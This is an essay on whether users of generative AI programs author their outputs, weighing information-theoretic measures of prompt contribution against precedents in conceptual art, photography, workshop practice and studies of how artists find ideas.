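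Kreminski connects the oatmeal with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce a thing exactly. A page filled with the letter *a* has very low complexity, because "print *a* three thousand times" describes it completely. A page of random letters has high complexity, because no description is much shorter than the page. Unlike surprisal, Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on any program's probabilities.

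The argument relies on a theorem by Rabii and Cook. Rabii's slides, *why oatmeal is cheap*, give a simplified version:

|G| + P(G) ≥ K*(G) ≥ P(G)

G is a generator, |G| is the length of its code in bits, P(G) is the logarithm of the number of things it can make, and K*(G) is the complexity of the most complex of them. The left side holds because any output can be described by giving the generator's code and specifying which output is meant. Suppose a generator is already at this limit, and a designer wants its most complex planet to be ten bits more complex without adding code. The generator must be able to make about a thousand times as many planets, because ten bits is a factor of 1,024. The code contains no new knowledge about planets, so most of the additions will look like the old ones.

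Kreminski counts a generative program's weights and the user's prompt together as the generator. The weights are the same for everybody, so outputs differ only because of the prompts and a little randomness that the program adds. When two people ask for a story about a cat pirate, nearly all the details in both stories come from the weights, so if both have a greedy captain and a storm in the middle, neither user chose those details.

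The theorem doesn't prove quite this much. It limits how many different results short prompts can single out, but the limit is high, since 50 bits can distinguish a quadrillion possibilities. It also doesn't limit how different those results are. "A sonnet about rust" and "a recipe for pickled eggs" are both short prompts, but the texts they produce will have little in common. For the results to be alike, people must also make similar requests, and the program must fill the gaps with its usual choices. Kreminski does say that the prompts must be similar, and cites several experiments in which people who used such tools produced work that was more alike.

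Kreminski's preferred remedy is to get more information from the user. Adding randomness also makes results more varied, but it reduces the user's share of the decisions, because the user doesn't choose what the random numbers do. A better tool would ask what the cat pirates mean to the user. They might be violent oppressors who force mice to serve on their ships, or cuddly residents of a sheltered island. Each answer adds information that the model's weights could not have determined, and after enough answers most of the story's distinctive information might come from the user.

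### What selection adds

Users also contribute by rejecting results. According to the trade publication Game Developer, Compton did this for *Spore* by looking through as many generated planets as she could and keeping a list of the good ones. She found this faster than writing a proper algorithm.

Information theory can put an upper limit on what this kind of selection contributes. Choosing one of N equally likely things conveys log₂ N bits, so choosing one image from 100,000 conveys 16.6 bits. Twenty such choices would convey 332 bits, but 61 of those record only the order in which the images were picked. Choosing a set of 20 images from a fixed pool of 100,000, roughly the numbers Chiang gave for Bennett Miller's exhibit, therefore conveys at most about 271 bits, or 13.6 per image. English has very roughly one bit of information per character, so choosing each image conveys about as much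 as 14 characters of text, the length of "a foggy harbor."

The total number of images makes little difference to the upper limit. With 20,000 images, the lower of the two totals reported for Miller, it would still be about 225 bits. The real figure is probably lower with either total, because some of the choices would be obvious to anyone. If 99,000 of the 100,000 images were plainly botched, picking 20 from the remaining 1,000 would carry only about 138 bits.

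Steering the program adds much more than picking from a fixed set, because each choice changes what the program offers next. Suppose the program shows four pictures at a time, and the user picks one to develop into four more. Each pick carries up to 2 bits. After 50 rounds the user has seen 200 pictures and contributed up to 100 bits, whereas picking one favorite from a fixed pile of 200 carries only 7.6. In the same way, twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one thing among a million if each question halves the remaining possibilities. But if the program ignored the picks and started again each time, the 100 bits would describe the user's clicks and very little of the final picture.

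Typed instructions add still more. "Make the dog smaller and move it left" has 37 characters, so it carries something like 37 bits, and 50 instructions of that length would carry about 1,850. The ceiling of 271 bits covers only sorting a finished pile, and Miller also manipulated his images repeatedly. Working out his actual total would require a record of the sessions, because a viewer can't tell from the finished picture how much work came before it. Kreminski illustrates this with a display of the many discarded versions behind a single image, all about as large and detailed as the final one. Kreminski thinks this is why artists who reject dozens of versions are puzzled when people call their pictures soulless.

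For writing, researchers can at least study the record of the exchange between user and model. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) describes a way to measure how much each turn in a jointly written story makes the partner's next turn more predictable. This comes closer to measuring steering than comparing one prompt with one finished text.

### What the share leaves out

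The formula of Xie and colleagues compares one input with one output, so it doesn't count any selection that comes afterward. Someone who generates 400 poems from the same prompt and publishes the best gets credit only for what the prompt predicts, just like someone who publishes the first. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that editing, selecting and arranging generated text may be significant creative work. *NIRVANA* (2026), a study of students writing essays with ChatGPT, instead measures the student's share of all the words added and deleted. Deleting the program's text counts as a human contribution, so students get some credit for rejecting it. But a student who thinks hard about a generated paragraph and decides to keep it gets no credit for that decision.

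If a user types a cliché such as "it was a dark and stormy night," asks for a spelling check and gets the sentence back unchanged, it scores close to the maximum because the prompt predicts the output almost perfectly. Xie and colleagues have another version of the measure for texts whose prompts are unknown, which estimates the least that a user must have supplied. The same sentence would score close to zero on that version, because a program could easily have produced it with very little help.

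The formula also treats the prompt as the user's own writing. Amin and colleagues point out that a user could paste in a detailed prompt written by another program, and the session record would look the same. They also found that users can game the score, because it rises with any unusual material the program repeats from the prompt, even if it is meaningless. In their tests, a headline padded with such material scored higher than a request that gave the program the article's key ideas.

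Sharma and colleagues tried to measure substance instead. They extract a list of facts from a text, have a program write a new version from the list, and remove facts until the new version is no more surprising than what the program writes from the task alone. For a news article, the task is the headline. The score is the fraction of facts they have to remove. The median was 0.7 for 100 articles by journalists and zero for articles the program generated from the same headlines.

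Because the program rewrites everything before scoring, the original wording hardly counts. This suits peer reviews, where Sharma and colleagues want to credit a reviewer who finds a flaw in a paper and lets a program write it up. It works poorly for novels, because an author who spent a year improving every sentence without changing its meaning would get almost no credit for that work. In this report's terms, the method measures ideas and omits the small-scale choices that Chiang thinks matter just as much.

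Xie and colleagues' formula counts wording, but only by how predictable it is, and they caution that its results do not measure creativity. "On counting the plates, he ascertained that they numbered three" is probably less predictable than "He counted the plates. There were three," because few novelists would write it.

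## Works made from instructions, found objects, chance, cameras and hired hands

Museums own many works whose artists did not choose every detail, and Wong uses several of them as counterexamples to Chiang's view that small choices make a work of art. Chiang's thought experiment of replacing every sentence in a thriller can also be applied to these works. If somebody could replace a work's details without making it worse, most of its value must lie elsewhere. Museums and dealers have made such replacements in some famous works.

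### Sol LeWitt's wall drawings

The American artist Sol LeWitt wrote the best-known defense of conceptual art, which is art in which the idea matters more than the object. LeWitt (1967) argued in *Paragraphs on Conceptual Art* that the artist makes all the decisions beforehand, so the execution is "a perfunctory affair." The artist chooses a simple form and rules for using it. LeWitt thought that the fewer decisions anyone makes after that, the better, because each one introduces someone's taste. LeWitt (1969) added in *Sentences on Conceptual Art* that beautiful execution cannot rescue a banal idea and that "it is difficult to bungle a good idea."

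LeWitt's view sounds like the ideal theory, on which a work exists in the mind, but it differs on what the artist has in mind beforehand. Croce's artist has a complete image before touching a brush. LeWitt thought that artists cannot imagine their work until it is finished, so they start with a rule. In his 1967 essay he called his method one way of making art, which suited him, and made no claim about art in general. He also said that conceptual art is good only when its idea is good.

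In October 1968 Sol LeWitt drew his first wall drawing, in pencil, at the Paula Cooper Gallery in New York, and asked the gallery to paint over it when the show closed. Later he had other people, whom he called drafters, do most of the drawing from his written instructions. An owner gets the plans and the right to have the work drawn. Roberts (2012), in *Like a musical score*, describes the confusion this arrangement caused in 1977, when two museums asked to borrow the same drawing from the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. After talking to LeWitt, the curators decided that it could appear in New York and Santa Barbara while staying on view in Los Angeles.

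A museum can therefore paint over every line of a LeWitt, have strangers draw new ones, and still own the same work, which seems to make the lines irrelevant. In *Sol LeWitt* (Ostrow and LeWitt, 2003), the critic Saul Ostrow told LeWitt that he had once followed a set of LeWitt's instructions, drawing a thousand random lines a day for ten days without knowing how the result was meant to look. LeWitt replied that its appearance hadn't mattered as long as the lines were spread at random. He said that the system is the work of art and the drawing is the proof of the system.

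How much the drafters decide varies from work to work. For *Wall Drawing 88* (1971), LeWitt specified a grid of six-inch squares with at least one line in each. The lines could not be straight, and those in each square had to run in only one of four directions. According to MASS MoCA's *Wall Drawing 88*, the drafter chose the direction, the number of lines and their form. For another drawing, at Oberlin College in 1970, LeWitt required at least two people to work on different walls without seeing each other's results. Two students did, and their drawings differed, as he had intended.

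Sometimes the drafters surprised LeWitt. In 1971 he sent instructions for a set of prints to an art college in Nova Scotia. One of them called for fifty dots placed at random, with a straight line connecting each dot. A student named Tim Zuck placed the dots by dropping rubber washers on a sheet of paper, then joined each dot to the next from left to right. This took 49 lines and looked like a graph of the stock market. LeWitt had meant every dot to be joined to every other, which takes 1,225 lines. Roberts reports that he balked at signing Zuck's print but soon accepted it, because Zuck had followed the instruction. Later that year LeWitt used the idea again in Boston and worded it more carefully.

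By then LeWitt no longer treated execution as perfunctory. He told an interviewer in 1971 that he wanted his plans specific enough for the work to come out more or less as he wished and general enough to leave the drafters some freedom. He also changed his mind, or perhaps his emphasis, about unexecuted ideas. In the 1967 essay he had written that an idea was as much a work of art as any finished product, but Roberts quotes a later remark that he never thought a thing was complete if it "existed only as an idea."

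Drafters needed more than the written instructions. In 2008 almost fifty people spent April to October drawing a hundred of LeWitt's wall drawings at MASS MoCA, a museum in Massachusetts. Cobb, one of the drafters, describes *Wall Drawing #343* in *A Perfunctory Affair*. LeWitt specified it in two short sentences as nine geometric figures on a black wall, with solid white backgrounds. Cobb writes that there are a million ways to draw a six-foot circle but only one way LeWitt wanted it. Cobb and an apprentice scribbled with soft crayon for about two weeks to fill in the white. LeWitt's longtime assistants told them to use large strokes, to draw rather than color in, and to expect their hands to hurt, none of which was in the instructions.

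A drawing could also follow the instructions and still fail. Scanlan (2009), in *A Sol LeWitt wall drawer*, reports that in 2007 drafters at Dia:Beacon, a museum north of New York City, finished *Wall Drawing 271* according to its instructions and LeWitt rejected it. The drafters roughed up the wall, repainted it and drew it all again. Scanlan can only guess at LeWitt's reasons, but the episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that a good idea is difficult to bungle. So the lines in a wall drawing can be replaced, but only with lines that LeWitt or his assistants would have accepted.

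Vacchio (2021), who researched the wall drawings for their official catalog, notes that LeWitt listed the drafters by name on the labels but always claimed full authorship. LeWitt let others execute the wall drawings but not his gouaches, which are paintings in opaque watercolor, telling Ostrow, "Only I can do the gouaches."

### Duchamp's urinal

Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is a urinal that he bought rather than made. In 1917 the new Society of Independent Artists in New York promised to exhibit anything its members submitted. Duchamp, a French artist on its board, submitted the urinal, or had a friend submit it, under the name R. Mutt. According to Tate's catalog entry, the directors narrowly voted to exclude it and declared that it was "by no definition, a work of art." An anonymous editorial in a magazine run by Duchamp's friends replied that it made no difference whether Mr. Mutt had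 made the thing himself: "He CHOSE it" and had "created a new thought for that object."

A manufacturer had designed the urinal, and Duchamp chose to buy it, turn it on its back, sign it, title it and submit it to that exhibition. He had already set constraints for what he called readymades, ordinary manufactured objects that an artist presents as art. He wanted objects that he found neither beautiful nor ugly, and Walker Art Center's *Marcel Duchamp Discusses the Readymade* quotes him saying that such indifference is "very difficult," because some detail always attracts you. But the photographer Alfred Stieglitz, who took a picture of the rejected urinal that month, thought it looked like a cross between a Buddha and a veiled woman.

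The original disappeared soon afterwards, so *Fountain* has gone through a complete version of the replacement test. With Duchamp's permission, the dealer Sidney Janis bought a secondhand urinal in Paris for a 1950 exhibition. Duchamp inscribed it, and it is now the Philadelphia Museum of Art's *Fountain*. Daniels (2019), in *The Second Half of the Readymade Century (1964–)*, explains that a draftsman worked out cross-sections for the 1964 copies, including Tate's, from Stieglitz's photograph. The photograph shows only the front, so the draftsman had to guess the profile. Duchamp wrote "OK" on the drawing, and a manufacturer of bathroom fixtures cast the urinals from it. These copies imitate a mass-produced object but were never sold in stores.

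This doesn't seem to have harmed the work much. In 2004, 500 British art experts voted *Fountain* the most influential artwork of the twentieth century, and no one suggests the shape of the porcelain was the reason. The poll asked only about influence, which is different from merit, but *Fountain* is still the best evidence that choosing and presenting an object can be enough to make an important work.

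Duchamp's urinal is weak evidence that ideas of this sort are easy to come by or that they keep their value. Anyone can carry out the idea for the price of a urinal, which is why doing it a second time adds so little. In a 1965 interview that Daniels quotes, Duchamp said that the danger of the readymade is "the ease with which it can be produced," and that tens of thousands a year would be monotonous and irritating. He made few readymades, and had already written himself a note to limit the number he made each year. *(Ab)Using Marcel Duchamp* dates the note to between 1911 and 1915.

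### Dropped paper and tossed coins

Some artists let chance decide the details. Around 1916 Jean Arp, a member of the Dada movement in Zurich, began making collages that he described as arranged according to the laws of chance. He is usually said to have dropped pieces of paper and pasted them where they landed. The torn squares in the best-known collage, now in the Museum of Modern Art in New York, lie in loose rows and hardly overlap. Falling paper rarely lands that way, so Arp probably adjusted the squares or kept the arrangements he liked.

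If so, the collage resembles a sorted pile of generated images. Chance produced possible positions, and Arp chose the papers, colors and sheet size and judged the result. Moving the squares around might easily spoil it, so the layout matters to the collage even though Arp may not have planned any of it. His contribution to the layout was to recognize that it was good.

For his piano piece *Music of Changes* (1951), the American composer John Cage drew up charts of sounds, silences, durations and degrees of loudness, then selected from them by tossing coins and consulting the I Ching. Cage said that his choices consisted in choosing what questions to ask, and he tried to accept the answers without judging them. The process took a great deal of work, because he had to decide which sounds went into the charts and toss the coins thousands of times. The finished score was as fixed as one by Beethoven,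 and the pianist had to play exactly the notes that the coins had selected.

In *Imaginary Landscape No. 4*, from the same year, Cage also left the sounds of the performance open. Trujillo, a philosopher who defends AI-generated art, cites it as a precedent because the players turn the dials of a dozen radios and local broadcasts determine what comes out. Cage's score, however, specifies the tuning and volume from moment to moment.

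A viewer can admire the arrangement in Arp's work, but any melody a listener admires in Cage's piece came from a radio station. Cage contributed the procedure, including the decision to leave the results alone. Both artists did more than describe a finished work and wait to receive it, though Chiang's critics are right that neither chose every detail.

### Photography

Photographers faced a version of this dispute in the nineteenth century. The poet Charles Baudelaire, reviewing the Paris Salon of 1859, called photography a refuge for failed painters and wanted it confined to humble record-keeping for the arts and sciences. Critics complained that light and chemicals made the picture and the photographer only started the process. Some photographers tried to answer this complaint by working more like painters. Henry Peach Robinson combined five negatives to make *Fading Away* (1858), a scene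 of a dying girl with her family.

The philosopher Roger Scruton argued in *Photography and Representation* (1981) that an ideal photograph, meaning one that nobody has retouched, records its subject but doesn't represent it. A painter can paint someone who never existed, and the painting shows its subject as the painter thinks of it. An ideal photograph results from light bouncing off something that was really there, whatever the photographer believed about it. If a photographer dresses a model as Venus, the model and the costume represent Venus, and the camera records them. Scruton concluded that an interest in a photograph is an interest in the thing photographed. He added that a photographer can't control enough of the details to express a thought through them, as a painter can.

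The strongest replies don't dispute the causal part of this argument. William King pointed out in 1992 that people look at photographs for many reasons besides curiosity about the subject, including how the photographer composed the picture. Dominic McIver Lopes argued in 2003 that even if viewers do see the subject through a photograph, they don't see it as they would face to face, because the photograph crops it and holds it still for as long as they care to look. A person who loves a photograph of a pepper doesn't get the same thing from the pepper. Dawn Phillips argued in 2009 that Scruton had treated two events as one. The camera registers light, but a visible picture exists only after somebody has processed what it registered, and that step can involve many decisions.

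Ansel Adams's *Moonrise, Hernandez, New Mexico* (1941) supports Phillips. Adams printed it from one negative for decades, and the sky is gray with streaks of cloud in the early prints but nearly black in the later ones. He compared the negative to a composer's score and the print to a performance, much as LeWitt compared his instructions to a score. If the early and late prints differ in merit, as many collectors think, the difference can't come from the exposure, which they all share.

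Chiang suspects that cameras didn't look like an artistic medium at first because nobody could see how many choices they offered. He thinks the difference between an amateur's pictures and a professional's now makes those choices visible, but he doubts that text-to-image programs will turn out the same way. Wong thinks he is repeating the mistake of the camera's first critics, a charge that Trujillo had already made in 2022 against opponents of AI art in general. History alone can't settle this. The camera's critics were wrong because photographers were choosing the light, the lens, the position and the moment, so anyone who makes the same claim for a generative program has to point to similar choices. Editing tools that let a user rework one part of a picture at a time provide some, but typing a request and taking the first result doesn't.

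Scruton's argument also applies oddly to generated pictures. No real subject was in front of the program as the villagers' crosses were in front of Adams, so a viewer can't be looking through the picture at one, and in that respect it is more like a painting. But the details don't express the user's thoughts, which was Scruton's other requirement, and the replies that defended photography against him rely on what photographers decide.

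### Rubens's pupils and Cattelan's sculptor

Long before conceptual art, painters sold pictures that other people had largely painted. In 1618 Peter Paul Rubens offered several pictures to the English diplomat Dudley Carleton in exchange for a collection of ancient marbles, and listed who had painted what. He had painted *Daniel in the Lions' Den* entirely himself. In *Prometheus Bound*, Frans Snyders, who specialized in animals, had painted the eagle. Rubens's best pupil had painted a picture of Achilles, and Rubens had retouched all of it. He asked 600 florins each for the Daniel and the Achilles.

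Carleton mostly chose the pictures that Rubens had described as his own. Rubens then assured him that the retouched ones were hardly distinguishable from originals. The two men disagreed about what the buyer should care about, though neither thought that Rubens had to paint every part of a Rubens himself. For the Achilles, Rubens designed the picture, trained the pupil and corrected the result. That is closer to making a work than to ordering one, because he could have painted any passage himself and repainted those he didn't like. Someone who edits a generated picture region by region may correct it in a similar way, but the program learned its style from other people's pictures, whereas the pupil learned his from Rubens.

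The Italian artist Maurizio Cattelan depended more heavily on hired skill. Daniel Druet, a French sculptor who had made figures for the Musée Grévin, the Paris wax museum, modeled several of Cattelan's best-known works. These include *La Nona Ora* (1999), in which a meteorite has knocked down Pope John Paul II, and *Him* (2001), a schoolboy-sized figure with Adolf Hitler's face, kneeling in prayer. A version of *Him* sold at Christie's in 2016 for $17.2 million, far more than Druet had earned for making it.

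Druet sued Cattelan's Paris dealer, Emmanuel Perrotin, and the Monnaie de Paris, the French mint, which had exhibited the figures. He asked the court to recognize him as their sole author, arguing that Cattelan's instructions had been vague. In July 2022 the Paris court ruled his claims inadmissible because he had not sued Cattelan himself. The judges also noted that Cattelan alone had given the precise directions for staging the figures, such as where they stood in a room and how they would play on visitors' emotions, and that Druet claimed no part in those directions.

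Cattelan's supporters welcomed the ruling as a victory for conceptual art, but the victory was narrow. The judges did not hold that a person with an idea for a wax figure owns the modeling, and their remark about staging leaves largely open who authored the figures as sculptures. They also credited Cattelan with more than the kind of idea a stranger might offer a novelist, because deciding where a visitor first sees the kneeling boy from behind is a detailed choice about how to use the room as a medium.

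*Him* also depends on a sculptor as skilled as Druet. Visitors must recognize Hitler instantly when they come round to the front, and a clumsy head would puzzle them instead of shocking them. Another skilled sculptor's version might have worked just as well, even with different details. Druet therefore has a stronger claim to credit as a sculptor than to sole authorship of the work, and a court that had to choose one author would have ignored part of how it was made.

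### Prompts compared with instructions

A prompt is much like a LeWitt instruction. Both are short texts that leave most of the details to whoever or whatever carries them out, and both can produce a different result each time. LeWitt reworded his fifty dots instruction after Zuck's print, as a user rewords a prompt that produced the wrong thing, and he rejected a drawing that didn't satisfy him. Trujillo argues on similar grounds that anyone who accepts readymades, minimal art and photographs as art should accept generated pictures too. Di Stefano (2026), in *Re-examining traditional concepts in aesthetics from the lens of AI*, likewise treats authorship as choosing and framing, and holds that the *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* became art because the French collective Obvious selected it, signed it with a piece of the algorithm and presented it.

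That is a reasonable argument that generated pictures can be art, but a weaker one for their merit. Two museums that carry out the same LeWitt instruction both have the same LeWitt, even if the details differ. But if Jason Allen had run his prompts again and entered another result at the Colorado State Fair, he would have entered a different picture, and perhaps lost. He chose his image for how it looked, so its details matter to its value, and Midjourney supplied most of them.

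Visitors to a LeWitt wall drawing can also usually read the instruction on the label, compare it with the wall, see how the drafter interpreted it, and try it at home. LeWitt told Ostrow that some of his works from the 1970s were meant to let people do this. People rarely see the prompt behind a generated picture, which is supposed to impress them without it. LeWitt also designed the gaps in his instructions, while most users of image generators leave gaps because they haven't thought about the matter or expect the program to handle it well.

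An artist could use a generative program as LeWitt used drafters. They could generate fifty pictures from one published prompt, hang them all beside it, and ask viewers to consider how the program turned the words into pictures. The pictures would be replaceable, and the work would be as good as the idea behind it. Sofia Crespo's request for a picture of a rare fish is close to this.

Such ideas aren't much like the stranger's premise for a novel, though both fit in a sentence. LeWitt traced his to Eadweard Muybridge's serial photographs of movement and to the plain cubes and squares of Minimalist sculpture. In 1966 he helped the sculptor Eva Hesse install a piece whose wires she rethreaded each time she showed it, and he later said the experience liberated his own work. Roberts credits Hesse with much of LeWitt's interest in letting each version differ. In 1912 the organizers of an open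 exhibition in Paris had pressed Duchamp to withdraw a painting, and Tate's entry suggests that *Fountain* was partly a test of whether organizers in New York would behave better. His idea was to send a urinal to people who had promised to accept anything, at a time when that promise mattered to them. In his 1969 sentences, LeWitt counted an idea as art when it dealt with art and kept to art's conventions.

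Readers expect a novel's value to lie in its sentences. They treat two books written from the same outline as different novels, and they would not accept a wall label in place of a chapter. Someone could print the premise about the widow and the lighthouse on a gallery wall and call it a conceptual work, probably a weak one, but a reader who wanted to know how she gave the deserter up would still need someone to write the scene.

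## What drafts and working habits show about where ideas come from

Wendig's remark that executing one idea produces others suggests that ideas often come out of the work itself. If so, people who hand the execution to someone else, or to a program, may lose ideas they would otherwise have had. The stranger who offers a novelist a premise assumes instead that the idea comes first and the writing follows. Most novelists who turn the offer down accept that order and argue only about how much each stage is worth. Several writers on art and craft have built theories around the view that ideas come from the work, and some drafts are complete enough to test it.

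### Theories of making

The philosopher Alain writes in *Système des beaux-arts* (1920) that wherever an idea precedes and governs the execution, the result is industry. Once a house has a finished drawing, a well-adjusted machine could build it a thousand times. A portrait painter can't plan every color in advance. The idea comes as the painter works, or even afterwards, as it does to a viewer, because the painter is also watching the picture appear. Alain allows that a musician may begin by deciding to honor a dead hero, but a mediocre musician could decide the same thing, just as playwrights other than Molière also had the story of Don Juan.

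Alain's best example is someone carving a walking stick. The carver notices a hint of an animal's head in a root, removes a little wood, and sees in the new shape what to cut next. Alain also imagines a sculptor who wishes the devil would instantly cut the marble to match his desires. Alain says this sculptor misjudges his own power, because artists could not exist unless people could execute far more than they can dream up.

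Alain's claim is partly true by definition, since he refuses to call planned work art. By that definition, LeWitt's wall drawings would count as industry. Like Collingwood, who denied that art needs a plan, Alain also leaves open whether the ideas that come during the work are important ones. A painter could settle the whole composition beforehand and discover only the colors while painting, and then the late ideas would be minor.

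In *Art as Experience* (1934), the American philosopher John Dewey described making as alternating between doing and undergoing, where undergoing means taking in the result of what you have just done. A painter who puts red next to gray sees the gray turn slightly green and has to respond. Eisikovits and Stubbs mention comedians who "write on stage," changing a routine according to the laughs and groans. Goldschmidt (2003) finds the same habit in designers and even in small children, who read new information off their own sketches and use it to refine what the sketch is about. People who use an image generator also act and then look, but one request settles thousands of details at once, and the next request can respond to only a few of them.

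David Pye, an English furniture maker, is often quoted in support of the same view. In *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968) he distinguishes the workmanship of certainty, in which the equipment fixes the quality of the result before work starts, from the workmanship of risk, in which the worker can spoil the piece until the end. Printing is an example of the first and writing with a pen of the second. Pye's risk is different from Alain's discovery, though. A calligrapher copying a psalm may ruin the page with the last letter without having a new idea, while a novelist who can revise every sentence runs little risk and may discover a great deal. Image generators also separate risk from discovery, because the user can't predict the picture but can easily replace a bad one, and so has no reason to be as careful as the carver.

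### *Guernica* in May and June 1937

Picasso's *Guernica* is a good test of how much late ideas matter, because few paintings are better documented. In January 1937 the Spanish Republican government commissioned him to paint a mural for its pavilion at the Paris world's fair. According to Hess, who writes about notebooks and drafts, Picasso was planning a picture of a painter and his model. He dropped it after German and Italian planes bombed the Basque town of Guernica in late April. He then made 45 numbered and dated sketches, and Dora Maar photographed the canvas from May 11 to June 4 as he painted.

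The subject and main figures of *Guernica* appeared early. Sandberg (1960), in *Picasso's "Guernica"*, counts four sketches of the composition and two of the horse on May 1 alone. Calvo Salanova, in *Photo Report of the Evolution of Guernica*, identifies all the main figures in Maar's first photographs: the mother with her dead child, the bull, the horse, the fallen soldier, the figure holding a light and the figure with raised arms.

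Some of Picasso's later decisions changed what the painting means. The soldier at first raised a clenched fist, which the magazine V-A-C Sreda describes as a communist salute. Picasso then put stalks of grain in the fist and a large sun behind it, and soon afterwards he painted the arm out, which left the middle of the canvas open. On May 20, by Sandberg's dating, he raised the horse's head, which had hung near the ground. Meanwhile he flattened the sun into an almond shape, and near the end he drew a light bulb inside it. The sun that began as background to the fist is now an electric eye above the dying horse, and it is one of the most discussed details in the painting.

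Sandberg says that the setting of *Guernica* was a street with burning houses until the last moment, when Picasso strengthened the diagonals and made it impossible to tell whether the figures are indoors or outdoors. He also turned the bull's body around, moved the soldier's body on June 4, and put a small flower in the hand with the broken sword. People often admire the painting for being about more than one air raid, and they are responding partly to changes Picasso made after the canvas was already full of figures.

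Maar's photographs aren't a perfect record. The studio was dark and the canvas over 25 feet wide, and Calvo Salanova notes that she retouched some of the images and rephotographed prints to strengthen them. But restorers at the Museo Reina Sofía, the Madrid museum that owns the painting, have since examined the paint layers with infrared light and found, for example, that the soldier first lay face down and that Picasso turned the head only when the work was well advanced.

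A follower of Croce could reply that Picasso had each change in mind before he made it, so the canvas only recorded a series of visions. No photograph can rule that out. But those visions would still have depended on what he had already painted, since he decided to remove the fist and raise the horse's head in response to a picture that already contained the fist. Each sketch and state also changed what he wanted from the next, so he wasn't choosing the best from a set of candidates.

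Picasso told the critic Christian Zervos in 1935 that an artist doesn't settle a picture beforehand and that it changes as the artist's thoughts change. But in the same conversation he said that the first vision stays almost intact, in spite of appearances. Sandberg quotes his advice to begin with an idea, "but a vague one," which probably summarizes these six weeks best.

In *The Life Cycles of Modern Artists*, the economist David Galenson (2003) divides modern artists into those who work from concepts and tend to do their greatest work young, such as Picasso, and those who work by experiment and improve with age, such as Cézanne. If he is right, we would expect Picasso to have planned *Guernica* in advance, which makes it a hard test of Alain's view. Yet Picasso still made large decisions late. However, Galenson's categories describe whole careers, and a painter may plan one canvas closely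 and improvise another.

### The art students and the table of objects

The psychologist Jacob Getzels thought that creative scientists differ from their colleagues less in solving problems than in finding them. A presented problem comes with a known method and a known standard for a good answer, while a discovered problem requires the person to work out what the problem is. Beginning in the 1960s, Getzels and the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied whether art students who treated a drawing as a discovered problem made better drawings. They described the study in a 1971 paper, reprinted in Csikszentmihalyi's *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), and in their book *The Creative Vision* (1976).

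Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi put 27 objects on a table in a studio at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a velvet hat and a gearshift. Thirty-one male students came in one at a time. Each chose some objects, arranged them on a second table and drew until he was satisfied, while an observer took notes and photographs. Their paper says there was no time limit, but Sawyer, who was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student, says in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the limit was one hour.

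The researchers scored three things about what each student did before drawing: how many objects he handled, how unusual his choices were, and how closely he explored them, such as by looking through the lens or folding the hat. They scored three more during the drawing: how late its final structure appeared, whether he changed paper or rearranged the objects, and how far the drawing departed from the arrangement on the table. Five well-known artists and critics, who didn't know who had drawn what, then rated each drawing for craftsmanship, originality and overall aesthetic value.

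| Behavior | Correlation with originality | With overall value | With craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three measures before drawing | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| All three measures during drawing | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| How late the final structure appeared | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.18 |

Students who explored more before drawing made drawings that the judges rated clearly more original, but not reliably better crafted. When the researchers removed the overlap among the three ratings, only the link between exploration and originality remained. The judges agreed with one another only modestly.

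Late structure, the measure closest to Alain's claim that the idea comes during the work, predicted almost nothing. Yet in his 2014 introduction to the reprint, Csikszentmihalyi remembers the study as showing that drawings whose basic structure changed along the way earned higher ratings than those recognizable from the first strokes. He also remembers 30 objects and photographs every three minutes, but the paper lists 27 objects and scores based on photographs taken every six minutes.

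How far students departed from the arrangement on the table while drawing correlated at 0.61 with judges' ratings of originality, more than any of the other five behaviors did. But the two scores may have measured much the same thing, since students scored highest on departure for moving objects and inventing new ones, and a drawing with invented objects is likely to look original. The departure score also doesn't show whether students planned the inventions or thought of them while drawing. The safest conclusion is that the more original students found their subject by handling objects instead of arriving with it. That counts against the view that ideas come suddenly and without effort, though most of the handling took place before students began to draw.

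Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi warned against concluding that touching more objects causes originality. They added that for much of history people had treated originality as an obstacle to great work, so other judges might have rated the same drawings differently.

Sawyer reports that five years after graduation the researchers traced 27 of the students, and that those who had explored most were far more successful. Of the 11 who had explored least, 8 had left art altogether. These are small numbers, and staying in art also takes money and stubbornness. In an 18-year follow-up of the wider group, Csikszentmihalyi found some of the most promising graduates working in real estate or remodeling houses, and one running a plumbing business in New Jersey. Women had scored higher than men on the creativity tests and in their teachers' ratings, but none was known professionally or exhibiting, while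 at least half a dozen men were becoming established. He concluded that studying only the individual, which he compared to "listening to one hand clapping," was not enough.

Later research supports a weaker version of the finding. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants and found an average correlation of 0.22, which means problem finding accounts for about 5 percent of the differences in creativity. The results varied widely between studies. Many researchers measure creativity with short tests, such as listing uses for a brick, so the average is weaker evidence about finished works than the Chicago drawings are.

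### What makers say about their own work

Artists often agree with Alain. In Artwork Archive's *What Happens When a Painting Takes Control of the Creative Process*, the painter Yvan Genest says he starts with an idea and always loses it along the way. He turns the canvas on its side or upside down, figures disappear and others replace them, and the final subject surprises him. In a text published by the Musée Elise Rieuf, the portrait painter Elise Rieuf says that when the image portraitists are looking for appears, it sometimes astonishes them.

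There are reasons to be cautious about such statements. Csikszentmihalyi watched students draw because he distrusted artists' memories, which he thought cut and embellished, and his own memory of the experiment seems to have the same faults. Painters may also remember the sessions when a picture surprised them better than the dull ones when they followed a plan. And a story of discovery is more flattering to tell a buyer than a story of following a plan, though the opposite was true in other periods, as when Renaissance painters stressed the intellect to distance themselves from carpenters.

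### Sanderson on what making does to the maker

In late 2025 the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson gave a talk about why AI-generated art bothers him, much of it about his own apprenticeship. In *The Hidden Cost of AI Art*, Sanderson (2026) first considers the usual objections. He dislikes the environmental harm and the training on other people's work, but says he would still object without them. He doesn't mind machines replacing people as such, and is happy, for example, to drive through tunnels cut by steam drills. He can't base his objection on quality either, because when the novelist Mark Lawrence published a set of short passages, some by novelists and some generated, Sanderson couldn't tell which one was by Robin Hobb, a writer he admires.

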